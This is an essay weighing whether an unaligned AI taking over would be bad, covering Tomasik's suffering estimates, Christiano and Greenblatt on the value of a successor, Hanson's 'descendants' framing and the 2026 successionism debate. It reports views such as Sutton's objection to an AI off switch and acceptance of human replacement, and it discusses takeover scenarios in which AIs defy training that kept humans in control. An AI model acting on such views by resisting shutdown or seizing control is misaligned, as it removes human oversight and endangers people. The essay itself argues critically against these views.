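In one technical sense, a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest description that would let someone reproduce it exactly. By this measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, because the only way to describe the random page fully is to copy it out. People who say they value complexity usually mean something more specific, such as a plot with surprises that make sense afterwards. An AI with many conflicting drives could produce endless variety without producing the kind of complexity people value.

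The world in the parable is empty because the AI is assumed to feel nothing, but it is uncertain whether a real one would feel anything. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggested in 2016 that a superintelligence might find it efficient to eliminate consciousness. People seem to need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks, and an experienced driver on a familiar road needs little of it. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might never need it. Tomasik doubts part of this, since searching a vast database might resemble the way a conscious brain recruits its different regions. But he agrees that paperclip factories, once built, would need few intelligent supervisors and that most of the work could be mechanical.

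Tomasik makes an exception for an AI whose goals themselves require a lot of complicated computation. So complex goals may make the resulting world more likely to contain experiences, but they don't make those experiences good.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, expects consciousness to be hard to avoid in AI. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has arguably evolved at least twice. He adds that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a system processes information, which a machine could also do. A commenter on his essay says many pessimists are unmoved because they think of intelligence as the ability to find the best means to a goal, and see consciousness as a separate feature of animal minds that a machine could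 do without. The octopus suggests that evolution can produce consciousness more than once in animals with nerves and bodies, but it is weaker evidence about a system that acquires its abilities by different means.

### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

In a 2018 essay, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed, Paul Christiano considered whether an unaligned AI could produce a worthwhile future. He counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what people want. He calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with aligned AI scores 1 and extinction scores 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to produce a future worth more than 0.9.

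When Christiano forced himself to guess, he estimated that the flourishing of unaligned AIs would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to build an aligned one. He thought that more reflection could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. An average of 25% could mean that every unaligned AI would produce a quarter of the possible value, so that none is a good successor. It could also mean that one in four would produce nearly all of it and the others nothing, and then it would be extremely useful to know which ones would.

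Christiano argues that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. People could simulate a planet until evolution produced an intelligent civilisation, then let that civilisation out to run the real world. These aliens would pursue their own aims, not ours. But if they came about in much the same way as we did, it is hard to see why their future should be worth much less than ours. Christiano imagines every civilisation in the universe doing this, so that each gives up its own world and gets another, and none has to risk extinction by building an AI it might fail to align. To stop selfish civilisations from exploiting generous ones, each would test its simulated aliens first and release only those that would make the same offer to others. He concedes that the plan is hopelessly impractical and "completely insane", but uses it to show that good unaligned successors are possible.

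One reader objected that aliens who pass a test for kindness are aligned, because people release them only after finding that they share an important human value. The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned", since kind aliens could still refuse to do what people ask. But the reader is right that Christiano has not described a good future free of human values, because his aliens share at least the concern for others that Yudkowsky and Soares want an AI to have.

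Christiano warns against extending this sympathy to every AI. He suspects that people who expect to be happy with whatever AIs choose to do are thinking of them as children. He finds it just as realistic to compare them to companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange goal derived from profit. He also worries that developers will soon be able to optimise an AI to seem so sympathetic that anyone who doubted its worth would look like a moral monster. Even if people knew how to build an AI that was probably a good successor, he would prefer an aligned one, because people could then keep thinking before doing anything irreversible.

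Nobody chooses or tests a rogue AI as a successor, so Christiano's argument offers little reassurance about one. A commenter on his essay notes that a takeover could be worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone. After such a war, alien civilisations could still arise within reach of Earth, and their members could have good lives. An expanding AI of no moral value might destroy those civilisations, or use up their resources before they arose.

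### Would AIs create as much welfare as people?

Barnett argues in a 2024 essay that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one. Aligning an AI changes what it wants, but a being that wants odd things can be just as satisfied when it gets them. He thinks a man's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip are about equally worthy. If getting the paperclip makes the AI feel good, a utilitarian should count that feeling as she would the man's. Barnett had already argued in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* that getting AIs to do what people want is a different aim from making AI development go ethically.

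A utilitarian could resist this conclusion by arguing that aligned AIs are more likely to want to create happy beings. Barnett finds this weak because people show little interest in doing so. Apart from having children, they mostly bring conscious creatures into existence for food. Most people would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to improve wild animals' lives. As far as Barnett knows, no country with a falling birth rate has considered the radical measures that a strict total utilitarian might recommend, such as forcing people to have children.

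He expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. The amount of consciousness in the economy would then depend largely on whether conscious workers were more efficient than unconscious ones, so it would be about the same whether the customers were humans or AIs.

An AI future could have higher expected welfare than a human one even if we doubt that AIs would be conscious. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they would be, and that a human future is certain to contain 100 units of welfare. If conscious AIs would also produce 100 units, the expected welfare of the AI future is 70. But if they would produce 150, perhaps because their minds are more efficient, it is 105. Barnett claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out that conscious AIs would produce more welfare than humans.

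This is a good criticism of anyone who assumes that a human future would be a utilitarian one. It also rules out a common comparison between AI and asteroids. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation at all, whereas a rogue AI would probably build one, and a utilitarian has to consider what that civilisation would be like. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a later essay along the same lines, accepts that a utilitarian could still consistently favour delay, for example by arguing that the AIs would not be conscious in a way that mattered, or that misaligned AIs would cause immense suffering.

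Barnett thinks a takeover would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would die. He considers alignment clearly valuable to anyone who cares about the people who exist now, and to anyone who wants the human species to continue for its own sake, though he rejects that wish as speciesist.

A commenter replied that utilitarians should support alignment even if Barnett is right, because it keeps options open. If people later discover that it would be good for AIs with inhuman values to spread through the universe, they can still allow it. Barnett answered that this is an advantage only if human values lead to especially good choices of this kind, which he doubts. He added that delay doesn't avoid replacement, since each human generation dies and gives way to another. But the commenter's point doesn't require humans to be especially wise. Some people already ask what would be best for all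 minds, and they can argue with others who have power. Nobody knows whether anything would raise that question under a rogue AI.

### Is human control four times better?

In an exchange with Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that human control of the future would be perhaps four times as good as AI control, judging largely by what he would think good after a vast amount of reflection. By the same standard, he thought his own control would be maybe three times as good as humanity's, which would make it twelve times as good as AI control.

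Greenblatt mainly worried that training might leave AIs with bizarre values, for instance by rewarding them for working out what would score well and doing that. Developers would also optimise them for narrow commercial purposes. Other humans learn much as he does and grow up in similar surroundings, so they are more likely than AIs are to reach his conclusions when they reflect. He also argued that because genes can carry only limited information, evolution had to give people fairly adaptable drives, such as empathy, while training can give an AI much more specific ones. He thought that caring about all conscious beings is a natural extension of caring about one's family and tribe, which evolution favoured.

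Barnett found the point about genes interesting but most of the other arguments unconvincing. He argued that people also learn to behave well because others reward them for it. Evolution did not select humans for utilitarianism, he added, whereas commercial training at least rewards an AI for giving people what they want. He found GPT-4 far more altruistic in conversation than most humans. He also questioned why being human should matter so much, since Greenblatt and a near-future AI would both have learned from 21st-century culture and a twelfth-century human would not have.

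Greenblatt admitted that his reasons were individually not very strong and that his views rested on a rather diffuse set of intuitions. He also rejected the view that AI control would be worth almost nothing. His factor of four means AIs would achieve a quarter of what humans would, which matches Christiano's guess. Neither man calculated his figure, so their agreement is not much evidence that they are right.

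The two also disagreed about how value would come about. Barnett expects most resources to go to ordinary consumption whoever is in charge. Greenblatt expects most of the value to come from the few agents who deliberately try to create it, because a computer used to create good experiences could produce far more of them than one used to run a business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of resources produces 1,000 units of welfare if its owner is trying to produce welfare, and one unit if not. If humans devote 1% of their resources to this purpose, each unit of resources produces about 11 units of welfare on average. If AIs devote 0.2%, the average is about 3, so human control is nearly four times better. If neither group devotes anything, the two futures are equally good. The answer therefore depends much more on what a small minority of humans or AIs would do than on the habits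 of the majority that Barnett describes.

We know that some humans care about the welfare of all conscious beings, but we can only guess whether AIs would. Another participant added that AIs that take over are not a fair sample of all AIs, because they will have defied training that taught them to leave humanity in control, which makes their training to be kind less reassuring. Greenblatt's factor applied to AIs that end up with power by default, and should probably be higher for rogue AIs.

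### Which future would contain more suffering?

If AIs can be conscious, they can also suffer. Tomasik rejects as too simple the popular idea that a rogue AI would at least end suffering by killing every animal on Earth, because the AI would create digital minds of its own. He gives what he calls "made-up estimates" of how much suffering a typical rogue AI and a human-inspired one would cause or prevent. Negative numbers mean suffering and positive numbers mean suffering prevented, in arbitrary units.

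| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers, virtual scientists and parts of larger programs | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | −10 | – |
| Wild animals that people insist on preserving | – | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature | – | −3 |
| Other simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
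| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Ways of making the physical universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Tomasik expects the rogue AI to run crueler experiments because it would probably have less empathy. It might need to run a great many, since some systems, such as brains and ecosystems, may be too complex to predict without detailed simulation. But human values have drawbacks too. Once made, a paperclip can last a very long time, whereas a happy life requires continual computation. People might also want video games in which the monsters they kill are conscious, or simulate a party without thinking about the spiders eating insects on the ceiling.

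On these numbers the human-inspired future contains slightly more suffering than the rogue AI's, by 18.2 units, but changing a single estimate can reverse the result. If the valued simulations produce 80 units of suffering instead of 100, the human total becomes −208.2 and the rogue AI's future is worse. It is also worse if the rogue AI's experiments produce 100 units instead of 80, which makes its total −230. Leaving out the speculative items about enlarging the universe widens the gap in the rogue AI's favor, to −110 against −158.2. Tomasik says that his analysis has huge error bars and that considerations he hasn't mentioned might outweigh everything else.

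The rogue AI's goal could make a much larger difference. An AI whose goal was to eliminate something, such as cancer, would have a reason to make the universe smaller, to leave less room for it. Tomasik suggests that the −100 for enlarging the universe might then become +50, bringing the rogue AI's total to −60. He guesses that such AIs are less common than those whose goal is to create more of something. If one rogue AI in ten were of this kind, the average total would be −195. He thinks people who mainly want to reduce suffering could therefore do some good by encouraging designs that, if they failed, would produce an AI with this kind of goal.

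Designers might also get human values almost right, which worries Tomasik more than a goal as foreign as paperclips. Suppose they want an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people, and it saves effort by leaving out some of the detail. The simulated people might go mad or suffer from mental disorders. A paperclip maximiser would have almost no chance of making this mistake, and people who were still in control could notice it and stop the simulations. The risk may therefore be greatest with an uncontrolled AI whose goals are close to human ones. A rogue descendant of a language model might be such an AI, so Tomasik's figures for a typical rogue AI do not obviously apply to it. If it also ran the simulations that humans value and shared human sadism, those two items would bring its total to −325.

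Someone who cares only about suffering therefore has no stable preference between the two futures, because small changes to invented numbers reverse it. Most people also care about art, play and the survival of the people they love. If the rogue AI would preserve none of these, they have a clear reason to prefer the human future, and that reason doesn't depend on estimates of how much virtual scientists suffer. Even on Tomasik's original figures, they would prefer the human future if they valued these things together at more than 18.2 of his units.

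## Is it prejudice to rank human values above an AI's?

People who prefer a human future because they want art, play and their families to survive are judging by their own values, and an AI with different values would judge differently. Some prominent people in technology think siding with humans is a prejudice. Tomasik takes this worry seriously and writes that challenging us-versus-them prejudices could be valuable. But a person can be partial to her species, to minds that work like hers, or to the things she thinks worth pursuing, and the charge of prejudice is much stronger against some of these preferences than others.

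### Sutton, Page and the charge of speciesism

Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all. He argues, in remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, that humans succeeded many predecessors, so it is rather arrogant to think that the human form should last for ever. He gave further reasons to David A. Price, who wrote a *Wall Street Journal* essay about people he calls the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price suggested that AIs might decide to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA.

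These are weak reasons to accept extinction. Species have often replaced one another, but this was presumably bad for the ones that died out. People can want their children to grow up without making the arrogant claim that humans are the best beings there could ever be. Nor do they have to think DNA is sacred, since they would be just as upset if their children died and had some other molecule in their cells. As for Sutton's comparison, parents don't want an off switch for their children, but they do spend years teaching them not to hurt people, which is roughly what developers try to do when they align an AI. If a child grew up and set out to kill the neighbours, most parents would want somebody to stop him.

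The best-known version of the charge is the word "speciesist". Philosophers who write about animals use "speciesism", by analogy with racism, for giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Elon Musk told a court in Oakland on 28 April 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had used the word against him. In that 2015 conversation, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and Musk worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that Musk also testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived.

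This is Musk's side of the story, and he had an interest in it. He was suing OpenAI, which he co-founded, for abandoning its non-profit mission, and he told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist. OpenAI's lead lawyer said in his opening statement that Musk had simply lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes". The *New York Times* had described a similar exchange before the trial, so the story predates his testimony, but that doesn't tell us how Page would describe the conversation or what he thinks now.

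In the newspaper's version, which Yudkowsky and Soares also quote, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources one day, and said that the best would win. If "best" means best at winning, this is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to be pleased. If it means most worth having around, there is no reason to expect the best to win, since something less valued can be the stronger competitor, as when bindweed crowds out roses.

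### AIs as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson offers a more developed argument for siding with AIs, or at least for not treating them as enemies. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he says that evolved things are generally wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. The advanced AIs people worry about lie in the future, so he counts them as our descendants rather than our rivals.

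Some critics reply that this is a silly metaphor, because AIs don't belong to our species and have no DNA. Hanson says he means it literally. He explains that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, some things tend to cause similar things in the future, which tend to do the same, and selection spreads such things wherever they can go. The later things are descendants of the earlier ones. Inheritance through DNA is a special case, and Hanson thinks human evolution has been mostly cultural for many hundreds of thousands of years. By this definition, a childless teacher whose pupils pick up her habits has descendants.

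Hanson accepts that someone who kicks a pebble into other pebbles, sending them off in the same direction, has descendants in his sense. He adds that these descendants aren't worth much, because they share few features with the person who kicked and friction soon stops them. A computer virus might be worth more, especially if it could change its copies, because its lineage might then last. A novel can influence other authors to write similar novels, though novels depend on people to reproduce far more than people depend on them.

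Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most features from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do extremely well by this standard, because they already inherit almost everything in our culture that they can, and their capacity to inherit will grow. He regards the storage of human features in DNA as temporary.

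Several readers objected in the comments. One thought the argument would change few minds, because people rarely care about descendants just because they are descendants. They care about particular people they know, and about humanity because its members share traits such as the capacity for human-like experience. Another pointed out that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring, and that Hanson hadn't explained why anyone should care about non-biological descendants. People care about human children because of instinct and tradition, and using the same word for AIs doesn't make people care about them too. The same commenter thought AIs were so unlike us in body and brain that they might as well be alien invaders.

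The complaint about the missing reason is the most serious. Hanson describes what evolved creatures tend to do, and people can recognise a tendency in themselves without wanting to extend it to every case that fits a technical definition. The comparison with alien invaders is less convincing, at least for language models, because they are trained on human writing such as letters and court records, which aliens would not have read.

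Even if we accept Hanson's whole framework, it gives us little reason to favor a rogue AI. One of his own tests is how much harm a descendant does to other descendants, and an AI that killed everyone would have killed our children. Another is how much it needs our support, and an AI that controlled the world would need none. By the time of a takeover, it would also exist alongside us and compete with us for resources, and evolved things treat such rivals with suspicion. We can indulge a descendant that differs from us and still stop it from killing our other descendants.

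Hanson's test of inheritance even gives people a reason to align AIs. If a descendant deserves more indulgence the more it inherits from us, an AI that inherited our concern for one another would deserve more of it than one that inherited only our skill at chemistry.

*Why I am not a successionist* defends preferring human descendants to an AI, even if the AI is better than they are. Its author compares human evolution from chimps with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become really smart and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The author would rather have our actual descendants spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and produced less objective "utility" in total. But the author thinks trying to build a worthy AI successor would make sense if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

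The llamas are a useful test because there is nothing wrong with their values. Anyone who still sides with the chimps must care about something else, such as whose descendants survive or whether the chimps agreed to be sterilised. An impartial judge could share the concern about consent. If the concern is only about whose descendants survive, Page's word fits, but we would still need an argument that wanting one's own kind to continue is wrong.

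### The successionism debate of 2026

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. It reached a wider public in May 2026 with Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), in which the journalist Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to build what he calls a "Worthy Successor". He told the audience that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more valuable than consciousness, which he described as a flame, with humanity as the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry it much further, and generate kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

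The guests did not all agree. Some were transhumanists, who want to improve humans with technology and preserve some version of them, perhaps as software. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with people and then direct its own evolution. A researcher from a large AI company was content for humans not to survive, because AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Hanson makes a similar point about inheritance, but the researcher went further, since Hanson's standard counts harm to other descendants against an AI.

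Samuel replies that value is always value *to* someone, not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to humans. She concedes to the successionists that people can't expect their species to look the same in a thousand or a million years. She thinks defenders of humanity therefore need a better answer than a list of fixed human traits.

It is hard to tell how many successionists there are. Samuel says theirs is not a fringe view, and mentions that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. But those who attended may not agree with its host, and at least one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Some of the coverage also exaggerates, including Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which draws on Price's essay. Sutton's remarks express acceptance more than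 hope, and he made them openly.

Musk's position has become less clear since he gave evidence. In October 2026 he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers thought Musk was saying AI should replace us, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The metaphor suggests that humanity's job is to start something more important than itself, but it leaves open whether people should survive afterwards.

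The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionism" misleads the public because it covers only one kind of "pro-extinctionism". Torres criticizes both Samuel and Häggström for using it. AI successionists want to build new, independent minds that displace us. Others reject this but want to *become* the successors by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks our species would die out either way. Ordinary humans could in theory live alongside these posthumans, but Torres finds this implausible because the posthumans would see them as useless and want the resources humans use.

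The distinction is a good one because it shows that people can object to replacement for different reasons. Someone who cares about *Homo sapiens* as a biological species has as much to fear from uploads as from AIs, while someone who cares about love, memory and curiosity may not mind uploads that keep these. But Torres goes too far in grouping everyone who hopes for radical enhancement with people who welcome extinction. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Calling him a pro-extinctionist assumes that enhanced people would get rid of everyone else, which would depend on what they valued.

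In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that successionism appeals to people close to AI development because it resolves a tension they feel. Some tell themselves that it is better if the good guys build the technology, or that the risk is not very high. Successionism is a less common way to resolve the tension, and it lets them believe they are on the right side of history. Ideas that dwell on the bad side of the human condition add to its appeal by making our replacement seem less tragic. This may be a good account of why some people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

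David Shapiro, a writer on AI, used to believe that AI should succeed us and still finds some of the arguments compelling. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), he summarises a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*: genes fix nearly everything about simple organisms, humans can also learn and pass on what they know, and machines could redesign both their software and their hardware. Shapiro takes this to show that there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. He is probably right, but it doesn't follow that people should make way for machines, just as a grandmaster's superiority at chess gives them no claim on a beginner's house.

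Successionists aren't neutral between human values and an AI's either. Faggella judges possible successors by his own values, just as people who want humanity to survive judge them by theirs. He thinks a universe full of conscious bliss is better than one without it. If a rogue AI ended conscious life and filled the galaxies with unconscious machinery, he would have to count that as a failure too, however much the AI wanted the machinery.

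### Species, minds and values

Suppose a town has to choose someone to run its hospital, and there are four candidates:

- a human surgeon who enjoys hurting patients
- a working software copy of a kind doctor's brain
- a machine whose thinking resembles nobody's, but which wants patients to recover
- a paperclip maximiser that would melt down the beds

Someone who cares only about species has to pick the cruel surgeon. Someone who cares only about whether the candidate has a human type of mind may pick either the surgeon or the copied doctor, but has no reason to pick the strange machine. Someone who cares about the candidates' values will reject the surgeon and the paperclip maximiser, and can happily pick either the copied doctor or the strange machine.

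Nobody would accuse this last person of prejudice against humans for turning down the surgeon. She rejects both him and the paperclip maximiser because neither wants patients to get better. So she can give up any partiality to her species or to minds like her own and still prefer some values to others, and she needs that preference to make the choice at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares dread a future in which people create thinking and feeling machines only to enslave them, but they still don't want a rogue AI to win. They also think people don't have to choose between protecting humanity and welcoming other minds, since holding off on superintelligence would serve both aims.

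The phrase "human values" makes these kinds of partiality easy to confuse. It can mean values that matter *because* humans hold them, and ranking those higher would be favouritism towards a species. Or it can mean things like kindness and knowledge, which humans happen to value and an AI could value too. One way to tell which a person means is to ask whom she would side with if people had all become cruel and only the AIs were kind. If she would side with the AIs, she cares about kindness regardless of who has it.

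Some human values would fail this test and are still not obviously prejudices. A mother wants her own children to live, and she wouldn't accept two equally charming strangers in exchange. She doesn't think her children matter more than other people's from an impartial point of view, and she would love them just as much if they turned out to be androids. Her attachment is to particular individuals and not to a species, so a person who gives up speciesism can keep it. A wish for the human species to continue for its own sake is different because it is about the species itself, so Barnett is at least using the word correctly in calling this wish speciesist.

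The charge of prejudice is strongest when it concerns how much suffering counts, since it would be hard to justify ignoring an AI's pain just because the AI runs on silicon. But we can give full weight to an AI's pain, such as a paperclip maximiser's suffering when its paperclips melt, without having to want the AI to achieve its goals.

### What happens if no values rank above others

A critic could argue that if it is wrong to favour your own species because it is yours, perhaps it is also wrong to favour your own values because they are yours. Avoiding prejudice completely would then require ranking no values above any others. Tomasik replies that someone who did this would have no reason to prefer any outcome to any other, and a small calculation shows that he is right.

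Suppose there are three possible futures. H is what humans want, R is what the rogue AI wants, and X is a future nobody wants, such as every planet ground into gravel and sorted by size. There are six ways to rank them without ties. In each ranking, the first future gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0, and all six rankings count equally.

| Ranking, best to worst | H | R | X |
|---|---|---|---|
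| H, R, X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| H, X, R | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| R, H, X | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R, X, H | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X, H, R | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X, R, H | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** | **6** |

Each outcome comes first in two rankings, second in two and last in two, so they tie however many points each place is worth. Pairwise votes don't break the tie either, because H beats R in three rankings and loses in the other three.

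If every possible set of values counts equally, all outcomes tie, no matter how many there are. Swapping H and R in any ranking that places H higher gives another possible ranking, in which R is above H by exactly as much. Every such ranking has a partner like this, so H and R get equal support overall. With four outcomes, for example, there are 24 rankings, and if each ranking gives its outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order, every outcome totals 36. Rankings that allow ties also come in such pairs. Utility functions are harder to count because there are infinitely many, but any way of counting them that treats the outcomes alike gives the same result.

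A more cautious person might refuse to add anything up, and say that one outcome is better than another only if *all* the rankings agree. But for every ranking that puts H above X, another puts X above H, so the rankings never all agree and she ends up with no preferences.

Counting all possible values equally doesn't help the AI either, though the argument began with a worry about being unfair to it. A person who did this would have no reason to prefer R to planets of sorted gravel. Even if she could stop the takeover, she would have no reason to do so or to refrain. She also couldn't object to prejudice, because thinking chauvinism is bad already means ranking some values above others. For her, the rankings that put a prejudiced world at the top would count as much as those that put it at the bottom.

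Tomasik's other proposal, counting only the values of agents that exist, avoids the tie by leaving out rankings that nobody holds.

### Could some weighting break the tie?

Perhaps we could keep all the possible rankings but give more weight to the simpler ones, just as scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose "as many paperclips as possible" takes so few words to state that the two rankings with R at the top count four times each, while the other four still count once. Then R scores 18, and H and X score 9 each. This breaks the tie in favour of the paperclip maximiser because its goal is easy to describe.

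It's hard to see why simpler values should count for more. A simple theory may be more likely to be true, but a preference isn't a prediction. A man who wants to own every stamp in the world has a simpler goal than a woman who wants to bring up her children well, and few people would give his more weight. How simple a goal is also depends on the language used to state it. In a language with a short word for everything that makes a human life go well, human values would be as easy to state as a wish for paperclips.

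Giving simpler goals more weight doesn't reliably break the tie either. "As few paperclips as possible" is just as short as "as many as possible". Suppose R contains the most paperclips, H contains some and X contains none. An agent that wants the most paperclips ranks the futures R, H, X, and one that wants the fewest ranks them X, H, R. If these two rankings count four times each and the others once, all three futures still tie, at 12 points each. Under this way of scoring, a ranking and its opposite cancel out when they have equal weight, so simplicity makes a difference only if some goals count for more than their opposites.

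Another possible escape is to spread one's belief over several moral theories, as many philosophers recommend for people who are unsure what is right. This does break the tie, and it is a reasonable thing to do. Suppose Anna is 60% confident in a theory that ranks the futures H, R, X. She gives 30% to one that ranks them R, H, X, perhaps because she thinks the AI might be happy, and 10% to one that ranks them X, H, R. If she multiplies the points by these probabilities, H scores 1.6, R scores 1.2 and X scores 0.2. (Philosophers disagree about whether points from different moral theories can be compared like this, but most of their alternatives also use her probabilities.)

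Anna weights values by how plausible she finds them, rather than equally, and gives three of the six rankings no weight. She would get a tie if she thought all six equally likely to be correct, but hardly anyone is that uncertain. Her 30% for the second theory isn't based on the AI wanting R. A theory doesn't become more plausible because a powerful machine wants it to be true, although a good argument from the machine might change her mind.

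### Preferring one's values without calling them best

People can prefer their own values without claiming that those values are objectively best. Some who accept the earlier arguments still feel that the preference is arrogant, because it seems to involve that claim. But a woman can want her native language to survive, and teach it to her children, without believing that it is better than other languages. She can understand why a speaker of another language wants the same for his. If only one of the two can survive, she has a reason to try to save hers, and neither of them has made a mistake.

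People can think about a rogue AI in the same way. They want their children to live and the AI would prevent it, which is reason enough to stop it. They don't have to show that the AI is irrational or that paperclips are objectively worthless. They may believe, as many philosophers do and Samuel seems to, that nothing is objectively valuable or worthless. A moral realist could go further and say that the AI's values are *wrong*, but the case for resisting it doesn't depend on her being right.

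The obvious objection is that a racist could also admit that his values aren't objectively best, and say that he simply prefers a world in which people of his race are on top. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that having a preference justifies it. But the rest of us don't have to refute him from a neutral standpoint. We oppose him because we think that a person's suffering matters regardless of race. We can often criticise him by his own standards too, since racists tend to rely on false beliefs about the people they despise, and might change their minds if they gave these up. But we can't oppose him while holding that no values rank above any others, because then his would count for as much as ours.

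A critic who accuses people of prejudice against a rogue AI has to argue about particular values and say what would be good about the world the AI wants. The accusation can succeed if people apply their own values inconsistently. Suppose Anna says that enjoyment is what matters, whoever has it. She agrees that an AI enjoys its music as much as she enjoys hers, but she counts only her own enjoyment when she compares the human future with the AI's. By her own standard she is treating the AI unfairly, and she should count its enjoyment too. If she does, and still prefers the human future because the AI would kill eight billion people who also enjoy music, the charge of inconsistency no longer applies, and the critic needs a different argument.

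## What follows if the values of every actual agent count equally?

Tomasik avoids a tie among all outcomes by giving equal weight to the values that actual agents hold. He concludes that someone who did this would be indifferent between humans and the rogue AI, but would prefer either to something arbitrary.

In the earlier example, H is what humans want, R is what the rogue AI wants, and X is a universe of sorted gravel. Suppose humans rank them H, R, X, perhaps because they slightly prefer busy machines to gravel. The AI ranks them R, H, X because humans make some paperclips. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, as before, H scores 2 + 1 = 3, R scores 1 + 2 = 3, and X scores 0.

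Counting every actual agent's values equally appeals to people who worry that their own values are parochial. They can't find a neutral standpoint, but they can take every agent's standpoint into account. Whether this makes them indifferent between humans and the AI depends on what they count.

| What counts | H | R | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each distinct set of values, once | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Each holder, with eight billion humans and one AI | 16,000,000,001 | 8,000,000,002 | 0 |
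| Each holder, once the AI has made ten trillion copies of itself | about 10.016 trillion | about 20.008 trillion | 0 |
| Each distinct set of values held by survivors, after a takeover that kills everyone | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Gravel comes last every time, so the second half of Tomasik's conclusion is fairly secure. Humans and the AI tie only in the first row, and only if we treat humanity as having a single set of values. If people have a thousand different sets, all of which rank H first and R second, H scores 2,001 and R scores 1,002. The AI could then raise R's score by building a thousand variants of itself whose values differ only slightly, for example in the ideal length of a paperclip.

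Counting each set of values once also gives one person with unusual values as much say as everyone else together. Suppose one man actually wants a universe of gravel. If his second choice is R, the scores become 3 for H, 4 for R and 2 for X, and the AI wins. If his second choice is H, humans win by the same margin. It's hard to believe that the outcome should depend on which of those two futures he dislikes less.

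### Copies and votes

Counting the agents who hold each value avoids this, since one man can't outvote eight billion people. But software is easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could multiply as fast as somebody could build hardware for them, and so could vastly outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. In the example, R overtakes H as soon as there are more than eight billion AIs.

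The AI might not need that many at once. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead to very frequent deletion and replacement of digital minds. Suppose the AI runs a million copies at a time and replaces each one after a minute. A census at any moment would include only a million AIs, but if we counted everyone who had ever held a view, AIs would outnumber living humans in less than six days.

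One could deny that an exact copy is a new voter. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether a copy is a distinct person or one more instance of the original. They also suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably change our constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones, for example by making people share their vote with their copies. This rule works whether or not a copy is a distinct person, and it seems fair to apply it to machines too. The AI and its ten trillion copies would then have one vote between them, and H would win as it did before the copying.

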